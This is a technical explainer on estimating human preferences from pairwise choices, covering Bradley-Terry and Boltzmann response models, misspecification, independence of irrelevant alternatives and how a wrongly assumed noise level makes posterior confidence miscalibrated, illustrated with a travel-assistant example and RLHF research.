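# Wrong models of human answers and overconfident preference estimates

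## The task of estimating preferences from answers

Preference estimation means working out what people value from their choices. Transport planners use it to forecast how many commuters will take a new railway, and AI developers use it to train language models on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. In both cases the estimator has only the answers, and must assume something about how people answer, including how they make mistakes. That assumption determines both the estimate and how much confidence is placed in it.

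Suppose an AI assistant plans trips for a new user and needs to estimate whether she cares more about time or money. It shows her ten pairs of plans, each with a faster plan and a cheaper one. She picks the faster plan seven times. The assistant then reports a 98% probability that she values time over money.

The assistant reached 98% by starting from even odds and assuming that a person who values time picks the faster plan 73% of the time, while a person who values money picks it 27% of the time. Each choice of the faster plan multiplies the odds on "values time" by 73/27, or about 2.7, and each choice of the cheaper plan divides them by the same amount. Seven choices of the faster plan and three of the cheaper one leave a net four multiplications, which gives odds of about 55 to 1, or 98%.

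The assistant assumed the 73% rather than estimating it from her ten answers. If it had assumed 62% and 38%, the same answers would have produced a confidence of 88%. If it had assumed 88% and 12%, they would have produced 99.97%. To deserve trust when it reports 98% confidence, the assistant would have to be right in about 98 of every 100 such cases. It can expect that only if 73% is close to how such users really choose.

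In *BED-LLM* (2025), a language model asks a simulated user about films and then recommends some. A second model simulates the user from one of 200 written profiles of film taste. The test scored the recommendations. *BED-LLM* mentions that forming appropriate uncertainty estimates may be difficult for a language model in such a task.

### The basic terms

A reward is a number that stands for how much a person values an option; economists call it utility. If the faster plan has a reward of 3 for this user and the cheaper plan a reward of 2, she values the faster plan more, by one unit. People can rarely report such numbers, so estimators use comparisons instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains. But comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as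 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. Rewards of 13 and 12 would lead to the same answers as rewards of 3 and 2.

The response model is the assumed rule that gives the probability of each answer, given the person's rewards. The assistant's 73% came from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the first option's reward minus the second's. A difference of one unit gives 73%.

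The prior is the probability distribution over possible preferences before any answers arrive, here the even odds. The likelihood is the probability that the response model gives to the answers received, under each possible preference. The user's particular run of ten answers had a probability of 0.22% if she values time and 0.004% if she values money. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the total is 1, which gives 98% for time and 2% for money.

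The prior influenced the result of that calculation more than it may seem, because it allowed only two kinds of user, each with a preference of fixed strength. A more cautious assistant could start by treating every value of her chance of picking the faster plan, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After her ten answers, the probability that she leans towards time, however slightly, would be 89%.

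A posterior over a continuous quantity like that chance is easier to report as a credible interval, a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) describes the usual 95% interval, which leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the posterior. The cautious assistant's interval is wide, from 39% to 89%, but ten answers probably don't justify a narrower one.

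Coverage is how often, over repeated use, such intervals contain the true value. If the assistant gives 95% intervals to a thousand users and 700 of them contain the true value, its coverage is 70%. An assistant is calibrated if its coverage matches the probability it states, so that its 50% intervals contain the true value half the time and its 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (2026), a paper on locating activity in the brain, plots coverage against stated probability. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. A curve below the diagonal means the estimator is overconfident, and a curve above it means the estimator is underconfident.

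A response model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces how the person answers, or when the modeller has fixed a parameter, such as the amount of noise, at the wrong value. For example, a traveller might prefer the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the beach. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. When the model is misspecified, a 95% interval may still have close to 95% coverage, but the usual theory no longer guarantees it.

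### Wrong place, wrong width, or both

An overconfident estimate can be centered on the wrong value, have an interval of the wrong width, or both. The two faults need different remedies.

In an example from *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), the assumed distribution had the wrong spread, but the estimate still converged on the target value. The nominal 95% interval, however, covers that value only about 56% of the time in large samples, and covered it 55% of the time in the paper's simulation. This coverage implies that the interval was about two-fifths as wide as it needed to be. More data would not have helped, because the interval and the scatter of the estimates shrink together. A method that corrected the width raised coverage to 92%. A posterior can also be too wide. In a simulation in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian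 Inference* (2026), the centre of the posterior was right throughout, but one constant in the method made the posterior overconfident when the constant was negative and underconfident when it was positive.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from finance of an estimate in the wrong place. It infers a simulated agent's attitude to risk from repeated choices by spreading probability over a list of candidate attitudes. In one run, the list did not include the agent's true attitude, which depended partly on the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. The posterior probability of a candidate that used the worst 30% instead went to 1.

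The winning candidate was close to the truth, and an adviser who relied on it might do little harm. But the probability of 1 meant only that this candidate beat the others on the list. The posterior probability doesn't measure how far the best candidate is from the truth, which depends on who wrote the list.

Real people can produce the same fault by not attending to everything they care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug passes to a person. If the response model assumes that her demonstrations reflect all her concerns equally, the posterior is misleading about how much she cares about that distance. The paper's method discards what the robot has inferred about neglected features and asks the user about them. In simulation, it outperformed the standard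 method by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions.

Widening an interval helps less when the model also leaves out something important. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of Bayesian uncertainty estimates, tested 90% prediction intervals from a model that lacked one relevant variable. When that variable had a modest effect, the recalibrated intervals reached 90% coverage and the unadjusted ones did not. When its effect was three times as large, neither did, although the recalibrated intervals came closer. The paper attributes much of the remaining failure to numerical problems, because the model gave very little probability to the region where the observations lay.

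For the user with the travel assistant, if only the width of the estimate is wrong, the assistant's 98% confidence might need to be 80%. It would still recommend the right plans but would stop asking questions too early. An estimate in the wrong place would be worse. Suppose the faster plan always appeared on the left of the screen and the user tends to tap left. The assistant would book faster, more expensive trips for someone who may not want them, and every further question of the same kind would increase its confidence.

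### Why wrong place needs an outside check

An error in the width of a preference estimate often leaves traces in the answers, for instance when they scatter more than the response model predicts, but an error in where the estimate is centered may leave none. Suppose a user is indifferent between time and money but taps the left option 73% of the time, and the time option is always on the left. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers for someone who values time one unit more than money, so it fits the data perfectly while wrongly concluding that the user prefers time.

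In the extreme case, answers alone cannot show whether people pursue their goals or act to defeat them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not settle the question. In choice models of the Bradley-Terry kind, the probability of an answer depends on the reward difference multiplied by a number for the person's reliability, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probability exactly the same. A traveller who values time and mostly chooses well therefore answers like one who values money and mostly chooses badly. Few people believe the second explanation for an ordinary traveller, but ruling it out requires background knowledge about people, however many answers are available.

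Evidence about whether an estimate is in the right place therefore has to come from something other than the answers and the assumed response model. Some common tests do not provide it. The standard way to measure coverage, as *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes it, is to generate many datasets from a known mechanism, fit the model to each and count how many intervals contain the true parameter. This works well for finding errors in the computation, but if the simulated people follow the assumed response model, it cannot show that real people do not. The simulated users of Merker and colleagues did follow the assumed model, so their separate study with human users carries more weight on this point.

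Predicting answers held back from the fit is a better test, but it has a similar weakness. A person who habitually taps the left option does so on the held-back questions too, so a model can predict those answers well and still misestimate the person's preferences. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) estimated people's preferences from pairwise choices in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. Restricting the model to a few dimensions that people can name improved its predictions of held-back choices. After a choice, the system also put what it had inferred into words, which the participant could confirm or change, and these edits improved prediction further. The edits come closer to an outside check because they give the model evidence other than the participant's choices, though they come from the same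 person and may be influenced by the wording shown.

The strongest checks compare the estimate with what people later do when something is at stake. In the early 1970s, before the BART railway opened, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed commuters around San Francisco and used a choice model to forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%. McFadden later reported in Access Magazine that the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons" because they had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and how much people would use buses once BART was running. Comparing only BART's predicted and actual shares would not have revealed these errors.

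### A short history

The idea that a scale can be built from inconsistent judgements is almost a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and he used the proportions of those judgements to space items such as handwriting samples along a line. A year later Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, for rating chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Luce derived the same rule in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. McFadden brought these ideas into economics with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published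 in 1974. In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), Plackett defined a probability distribution over whole rankings and applied it to voting data. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir combined a prior over rewards with a likelihood of the same exponential form to get a posterior over what an expert wants, given the expert's actions. Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to neural networks in 2017, and developers of language models now use the same rule to fit reward models to people's choices between replies.

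### A respondent who lapses

Christiano and colleagues did not use the Bradley-Terry rule unaltered. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, on the grounds that people make errors at a constant rate that does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. The respondent in the calculations of later sections has this habit. On nine questions in ten she answers by the Bradley-Terry rule. On the tenth she lapses, meaning that she answers at random whatever the stakes, and half of those answers land on A by luck:

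P(choose A) = 0.05 + 0.9 × logistic(reward of A − reward of B)

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of A, Bradley-Terry | Chance of A, lapsing respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95.0% |

Her departure from the model is very mild. Her lapses favour neither option, and on close questions she is hard to tell from a respondent who never lapses. The difference shows on easy questions. At a reward difference of 8, a Bradley-Terry respondent picks the worse option about once in 3,000 questions, while she picks it about once in 20.

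An estimator that assumes the plain Bradley-Terry model is misspecified for her, but a single pair of options can't reveal the error. If A beats B by two units of reward, she prefers A at odds of about 5.4 to 1, and the model can match those odds exactly with a reward difference of 1.68. A third option reveals the error because, under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain, a property that Hamilton and colleagues trace to Good in 1955. If B also beats C by two units, the model predicts odds for A over C of 5.4 times 5.4, or about 29 to 1. Her real odds are 14 to 1, so no choice of rewards for the three options fits all three pairs.

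## Writing down the response model and computing the posterior

The travel assistant took its 73% from the Bradley-Terry model, but we have not yet explained why choices should follow that curve. The usual justification starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles twice choose the same way only about 75–85% of the time.

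### From noisy impressions to the Boltzmann rule

One simple account of this inconsistency is that people perceive each option's fixed reward plus a random error, and pick the option with the highest total. The choice rule depends on the distribution of the error. Thurstone assumed a normal curve. The Boltzmann rule comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), where σ sets the spread. Chen and Liu describe it as an approximation to the normal curve with slightly heavier tails, which allow more aberrant answers. Its main advantage is that it simplifies the algebra.

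To see how, turn each impression u into a waiting time, t = exp(−u/σ), so that the highest impression becomes the shortest wait. If u is a reward r plus a Gumbel error, the probability that the wait exceeds s is exp(−s × exp(r/σ)). An alarm that is equally likely to ring at any moment has exactly this kind of waiting time, and here its rate is exp(r/σ). The person's choice is now a race between alarms, and the chance that a given alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. With β standing for 1/σ, this gives

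P(choose j) = exp(β × r_j) / [exp(β × r_1) + … + exp(β × r_J)]

which is the Boltzmann rule. A large β means small errors. The reasoning also runs backwards. As *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) recounts, McFadden showed in 1974 that choices can follow this formula only if the errors have this type of distribution.

The derivation requires errors to be independent across both options and questions. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the same formula describes one person whose impressions vary and a population of people with fixed but different tastes. The difference matters a great deal when an estimator questions one person repeatedly. If a traveller's "error" about a hotel is really a lasting fondness for its garden, asking about that hotel again brings the same answer, which the model wrongly counts as new evidence.

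### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the same rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* without any account of noise. They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption, so they select the one with the most entropy, meaning the most evenly spread pattern with that average shortfall, because any other would build in information that the assumption doesn't provide.

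The task is to maximise −Σ p_j ln p_j while holding Σ p_j r_j at the best reward minus ε and Σ p_j at 1. Setting the derivative for each p_j to zero gives ln p_j = β r_j + a constant, where β is the multiplier on the reward condition. Taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann rule. Each average shortfall ε corresponds to one β. When two options differ by one unit of reward, a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0 (random choice), 0.27 gives β = 1, and 0.12 gives β = 2.

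This argument supports the exponential form for one set of options, but it doesn't show that the same β applies to every question. A person who accepts an average shortfall of 0.27 on every question has β = 1 when two options are one unit apart, but β = 0.66 when they are four units apart. The argument also concerns what the estimator knows, not how people behave. The respondent who lapses on a tenth of questions has an average shortfall too, but her choices don't follow the Boltzmann rule.

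### Pairs, rankings and other behaviour

With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann rule by exp(β × r_A) leaves the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B))]

For a ranking, the race continues after the first alarm rings. The alarms are memoryless, so the rest start again at their old rates, and second place is another Boltzmann choice among the remaining options. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of these successive choices, which is the Plackett-Luce model. If three holidays have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the best one comes first with probability 67% and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 73%, so the person produces the correct ranking 49% of the time.

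Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to behaviour that doesn't look like answering a question. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen to have it stop where it is rather than carry on along its planned path. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen one push from all the possible pushes. Even a row of aligned shoes by a door is evidence of what somebody wanted. In each case the estimator specifies the options and what each would have led to, then applies the Boltzmann rule. The paper calls this a reward-rational choice.

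The weak point of a response model is its assumption about which options the person had. In a comparison, these are the options the person was shown, but in most other cases the estimator has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse inferences. Suppose a traveller books an expensive train because the cheap one has sold out. An assistant that assumes both were available will infer that she cares little about money. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a 2021 study by Freedman and others found that the harm from such mistakes ranged from none to drastic, depending on the mistake.

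### The likelihood and posterior for a linear reward

An estimator usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so it doesn't have to estimate a separate reward for every possible trip. For the travel assistant, the features could be hours saved and money saved, in tens of dollars, with weights w₁ and w₂. If one plan is two hours faster and $30 more expensive than another, its reward is higher by 2w₁ − 3w₂. For a user with weights of 1 and 0.5, the difference is 0.5, and with β = 1 she picks the faster plan 62% of the time.

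For answer i, let x_i be the features of the chosen plan minus those of the rejected plan, and let w·x_i be the weighted sum of those differences. The posterior is

P(w | answers) ∝ prior(w) × the product over all answers of 1 / [1 + exp(−β × w·x_i)]

When a question has more than two options, its factor is the Boltzmann probability of the chosen option. For a ranking, the factor is the Plackett-Luce product.

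Multiplying the factors together assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are known. The rescaling constant, which the sign "∝" leaves out, usually has no simple formula, so estimators draw random samples from the posterior or approximate it near its peak. The peak is easy to find because the logarithm of this likelihood curves downward everywhere and so has no lower local peaks where a search could get stuck.

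### Only β times the reward matters

In all of these formulas, β appears only as a multiplier of the reward. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a β of 2 gives each answer with the same probability as a user with weights of 2 and 1 and a β of 1, so no number of answers can distinguish them. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) calls this a scale redundancy. Many papers remove it by setting β to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) does so "for simplicity".

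That convention is harmless when the size of the weights is free to adjust and the prior has little influence. If the user's β is really 2, the estimated weights are twice as large as they should be, but the predicted choices and the ranking of the plans are still right. The estimated value of an hour of her time is still $20, because it depends on the ratio of the weights.

A wrong β does damage when something else fixes the size of the reward. Estimators often normalise the weights, for example by making them add up to 1. Suppose every question trades two units of time against two units of money, and the user picks the faster plan 73% of the time, so that β × 2(w₁ − w₂) = 1. The estimated weights then depend entirely on the assumed β:

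| Assumed β | Weight on time | Weight on money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The same answers can mean that she cares nothing about money or that she cares about it more than half as much as she cares about time. Chen and Liu also normalise the utilities, fixing the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, but they estimate the noise level together with them.

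A fixed list of hypotheses has the same effect. The assistant in the opening example considered only two kinds of user, each preferring a different plan by one unit of reward, so the logarithm of its final odds was exactly 4β. Its confidence therefore changed a lot with the assumed chance that a user picks the preferred plan. Chances of 62%, 73% and 88% correspond to β values of 0.5, 1 and 2.

An informative prior also fixes the scale, though less rigidly. Suppose the prior on the reward difference between two plans is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the difference is probably within one unit of zero, and the user then picks the faster plan 73 times out of 100. With β = 1, the peak of the posterior corresponds to a 72% chance of picking it. With β = 0.2, the same prior implies that nearly all choices are close to 50/50, and the peak corresponds to only 61%. Betancourt warns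 that when estimators measure every reward relative to one reference option, as they often do, independent priors on the original rewards don't correspond to independent priors on the relative ones.

When an estimator combines several kinds of feedback, each kind has its own β, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. Multiplying all the βs by the same number is still harmless, but getting their ratio wrong distorts the relative sizes of the estimated preferences. Suppose A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C. The user compares A with B by tapping quickly on her phone, with a β of 0.5, and compares B with C carefully at her desk, with a β of 2. An estimator that sets β to 1 for both will find gaps of 0.5 and 2, and conclude that the second gap is four times the first when they are equal. Pooling answers from a careful person and a careless one can cause the same error.

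### Where the width of the posterior comes from

With many answers, the posterior is close to a normal curve centered on the best-fitting value. The more sharply the log-likelihood bends there, the worse nearby values fit, and the narrower the posterior is.

Take n answers about one pair of options, in which the user picks A k times. Let d be the reward difference and p the probability of picking A that the model predicts for that d. The log-likelihood is k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p). Since p changes with d at the rate β p(1 − p), the slope of the log-likelihood is β(k − np), and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is −β² n p(1 − p). The standard error is one over the square root of the curvature's size:

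standard error = 1 / [β × √(n p(1 − p))]

With several weights, the curvature is the sum of the matrices β² p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ over the answers, and the inverse of this sum gives the variances of the weights.

The number of times she picked A, k, appears in the slope but not in the curvature. The answers determine where the peak is, and for a given peak the width depends only on the questions and the model. The formula uses p(1 − p), the variance a single answer should have if the model is right, and does not measure how much the answers actually varied.

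Suppose a user picks the faster plan over the cheaper one in 70 of 100 answers. With β = 1, the estimated difference is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.3. Now suppose she gave those answers in ten sittings of ten and repeated her first answer throughout each sitting, choosing the faster plan in seven sittings and the cheaper one in three. She made only ten decisions, so the standard error should be about 0.69 and the interval should run from −0.5 to 2.2, which leaves open whether she prefers the faster plan. But the model gives the same narrow interval as before, because the total is still 70 out of 100.

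Ordinary linear regression has some protection against bad fit because it estimates the noise from the scatter around the fitted line, so its intervals widen when the scatter is large. The Boltzmann model has no separate noise term to estimate. If answers are noisier than expected and the size of the reward is free, the model can adjust only by lowering the estimated reward, which moves p towards one half and reduces the standard error. The standard error is 0.33 when the user picks A in 90 of 100 answers, but 0.20 when she picks it in 60. The sandwich variance, by contrast, uses the observed scatter.

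The curvature also shows how a wrong β affects the width of the posterior when the weights have a fixed size. In the example with weights that add up to 1, doubling the assumed β moves the estimate and halves its standard error. With the same 400 answers, the 95% interval for the weight on time is 0.69 to 0.81 if the estimator assumes β = 1 and 0.60 to 0.65 if it assumes β = 2, so the two intervals don't overlap.

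### Near-copies and independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β × (r_A − r_B)), regardless of the other options available. This is Luce's axiom, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets an estimator combine answers about different sets of options, but it is often false. The rule gives too high a combined probability to two options that people see as similar, an objection McFadden traces to Debreu in 1960.

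Suppose a traveller likes a beach house (A) and a mountain cabin (B) equally. The assistant also offers B', the cabin next door, which is the same in every way that matters to her. Half the time she feels like the beach and picks A. The other half she feels like the mountains and picks B or B' at random. Her choices are therefore 50% A, 25% B and 25% B'.

She picks A twice as often as B, so the fitted model with β = 1 puts A ahead by ln 2, or 0.69. The two cabins have practically the same features, so a linear reward treats them as equal and leaves one difference, d, to estimate, with P(A) = exp(d) / [exp(d) + 2]. At the best fit this probability is one half, so the standard error after 100 answers is 1/√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. The estimate is then 3.5 standard errors above zero, and the assistant reports a 99.97% probability that she likes the beach house more, although she is indifferent.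 If it estimated a separate reward for each cabin, the standard error would be 0.24 and the false preference would still be 2.8 standard errors. With a single reward for both cabins, the false preference would reach 7 standard errors after 400 answers.

The model wrongly assumes that the errors are independent. Whatever makes her feel like the mountains on a given day raises her impression of both cabins. Checking the fit won't reveal this, because the model reproduces the shares of 50%, 25% and 25% exactly. Betancourt notes that answers about a single set of options can never show how choices would change if the set changed. A question about A and B alone would expose the error, because the model predicts that she picks A 67% of the time, but she picks it half the time.

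An additional option is sometimes relevant. In Betancourt's example, a second bus differs from the first only in its paint. It should take no passengers from cars if it merely duplicates the first bus, but it might if it shortens the wait. He suggests leaving out options that are not distinct enough or using a model in which similar options share part of their error. *LESS is More* (2020) takes a related approach for robots that predict human movement. If a person can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, adding two more paths on the right lowers the Boltzmann probability of going left from 50% to 25%. In the paper's model, the person first chooses among features of the paths and then among paths that share them. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this model described human feedback better than the standard rule.

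The same error can reverse a preference in language model training. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. When each query contained one answer of each kind, the fitted reward was higher for the GPT-4 answers, which most annotators preferred. It was higher for the GPT-3.5 answers when each query contained one of them and three GPT-4 answers. If 60% of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style and split their choices evenly among its three answers, each of those gets 20%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 40%. By this arithmetic, the preference reverses whenever fewer than 75% of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style.

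Asking only about pairs would solve the problem for the traveller, who splits evenly between the beach house and either cabin, but not for answers pooled from people with different tastes. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit to pooled pairwise answers can change substantially when someone adds a near-copy of an existing option, because the fit ranks options by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose A beats B in 80% of answers, while C beats A in 60% and B in 65%. C has the higher average, 62.5% against 60% for A. If someone adds a copy of B with the same win rates, A moves ahead with 67% against 63%, even though most people still prefer C to A.

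In a case study with descriptions of Paris and a language model playing three types of annotator, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each option by how much of the space of possible options lies closest to it, so that near-copies share a weight. With these weights, adding near-copies left the rewards in the case study roughly the same. The paper doesn't claim that near-copies are common in practice.

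Pooling also causes a problem that no weighting can fix. If two people together pick A over B 75% of the time, each might have a reward difference of 1.1, or one might be indifferent while the other has a difference of 20. The average difference is 1.1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average reward for such a population, even from unlimited answers.

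### Why one ranking may not be worth four choices

A ranking of five options enters the likelihood as four successive choices, made from five options, then four, three and two. When the options are close in value, the ranking provides about 3.4 times as much information as the first choice alone, so the interval is a little over half as wide. This relies on the Plackett-Luce assumption that each stage is a fresh choice with the same β. People may instead decide on an approach once and use it for the whole ranking.

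Suppose a user ranks five hotels with evenly spaced prices. On some days she wants a bargain and ranks them from cheapest to most expensive, but just as often she wants luxury and reverses the order. On average, price has no effect on her choices. But each ranking reflects a single decision, and the model counts it as four choices that happen to agree.

We can calculate the resulting overconfidence from the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood when the weight on price is zero. At each stage, the slope is the price of the chosen hotel minus the average price of those still available. Measured in price steps, the four stages contribute 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, all with the same sign, so the total slope for each ranking is either 5 or −5. The curvature is the variance of the available prices, summed over the stages, which gives 2 + 1.25 + 0.67 + 0.25 = 4.17. Under the model, the typical size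 of the total slope would therefore be √4.17, or 2.04. The estimate actually varies 2.4 times as much as the model implies, and after many rankings a 95% interval has about 58% coverage. If she gave only her first choice each day, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.4 and have about 83% coverage. If she compared only one pair each day, the interval would be correct.

Using one β for every stage can also bias the estimate. People may think hard about their favourite and fill in the rest carelessly. In the extreme case, where only first place reflects the person's rewards and the other places are random, the fitted rewards shrink to about 30% of their true size when the options are close in value. This does no harm if only the ratios between weights matter and there is no other kind of feedback. If the rankings are combined with pairwise answers under the same β, the shrunken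 rewards pull the joint estimate down, and each ranking counts as four choices. If the lower places seem unreliable, the estimator can leave them out. The Plackett-Luce probability of the top places is the first few factors of the product, so dropping the later ones requires no other change to the model.

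## Setting the noise level

A wrong value of β can make an estimator far too confident even when the rest of the response model is right.

Suppose the travel assistant starts with even odds that a user prefers every faster plan by one unit of reward or every cheaper plan by one unit. Its users have a β of 0.5, so they pick the plan they prefer 62% of the time, but the assistant assumes a β of 2, which would make that 88%. It asks one user ten questions, and she picks the faster plan six times and the cheaper plan four times. A lead of two answers multiplies the odds by exp(2β), so the assistant calculates odds of 55 to 1 and reports a 98% probability that she prefers faster plans. With the right β, the odds would be 2.7 to 1 and the probability 73%.

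| Split of the ten answers | Share of sessions | Stated confidence | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 6–4 | 34% | 98% | 73% |
| 7–3 | 27% | 99.97% | 88% |
| 8–2 | 15% | 99.9994% | 95% |
| 9–1 or 10–0 | 6% | over 99.9999% | 98% or 99% |

The assistant reports at least 98% confidence in about 82% of sessions, and it is right in about 84% of those. With either value of β, it favours the plan the user chose more often, so only its confidence is wrong. This makes no difference if the assistant has to book a trip immediately, but it does harm when the assistant uses its confidence to decide whether to ask another question, or whether to book without checking with the user.

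### Why too high is worse than too low

We can compare errors in the two directions by scoring each session as −ln of the probability the assistant gave the true hypothesis. Lower is better, since a confident correct answer scores close to 0 and a confident wrong one scores very high. The average over all sessions is 0.45 with the right β, 0.57 if the assumed β is four times too low, and 0.85 if it is four times too high. An assistant that ignored the answers and always said 50% would score 0.69. Assuming too low a β therefore wastes some information, but assuming one more than about three times too high makes the stated probabilities worse than if the assistant had never asked.

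Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain this asymmetry with three propositions. The most important is that, under a person's true rewards, the probability of her picking an option g units worse than the best one is at most exp(−β × g). Suppose she mistakenly picks an option two units worse than the best. Under her true rewards, that mistake has a probability of 12% if the estimator assumes β = 1, but only 0.005% if it assumes β = 5. With the higher value, the estimator will move nearly all its probability to other rewards that make the mistaken choice sensible, if its list contains any.

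They also argue that the estimator becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. Their proof compares β = 0, where the answers have no effect on the estimate, with the limit of large β, where only the rewards that make the person's choice the best one keep any probability. Confidence rises steadily between these extremes when the hypotheses are mirror images, like the assistant's, but it need not in general. Suppose A is better than B by either 0.1 or 3 units, with equal probability, and the person picks A. The probability of the larger gap is 50% at β = 0, 64% at β = 1 and 50% again at β = 100, because a person who almost never errs would pick A in both cases.

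The remaining proposition is that if the person never makes mistakes, her true rewards fit her answers best whatever β the estimator assumes. This would make a low β safe even for very reliable people. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With it included, a reward gap of 3 units always makes a choice of A more likely than a gap of 0.1 does, even if the true gap is 0.1. The case for a low β therefore depends on the other arguments and on experiments.

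### Experiments with a fitted β

In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a robot learns how much a person values four colours of tile on a ten-by-ten grid. It considers 1,000 possible sets of values, all of the same overall size, so it cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. The simulated person demonstrates a route, compares two routes or stops the robot partway along one.

To calibrate the robot, the researchers gave the person four known sets of values, collected five answers for each and chose the β that made those answers most probable. The robot then got five answers about an unknown set, and the researchers measured its regret, the reward it lost by acting on its estimate. When the person was much noisier than β = 1, a robot that assumed 1 did far worse than one with a fitted β, which did nearly as well as a robot that knew the true value. When the person was more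 reliable than β = 1, assuming 1 added little regret.

Fitting β also helped with some people who did not follow the Boltzmann rule. The team simulated biases using the approach of a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan. For a person who was both short-sighted and overly attentive to intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. A lower β makes the robot give less weight to such a person's answers, which limits the damage from the bias without correcting it. Fitting did not help with a person who was over-optimistic about where moves would lead. The best β for that person varied a lot from one set of tile values to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not work well for unknown ones.

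The team then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of tile values. The team made the demonstrations hard by running the screen at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the participant did nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw how many steps were spent on each colour. The team fitted β on four sets of values and tested it on the fifth.

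A fitted β beat the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these results are weaker evidence about people in general than the p-values suggest. The participants were also pursuing values shown on a screen, and people may be more or less careful when the preferences are their own.

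### What a low β costs

Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it when no accurate estimate is available. The main drawback is having to ask more questions. Suppose the travel assistant's users still have a β of 0.5, and it keeps asking questions until its confidence reaches at least 95%.

| Assumed β | Lead needed to stop | Average number of questions | How often it is right |
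|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 82% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 6 | 22 | 95% |
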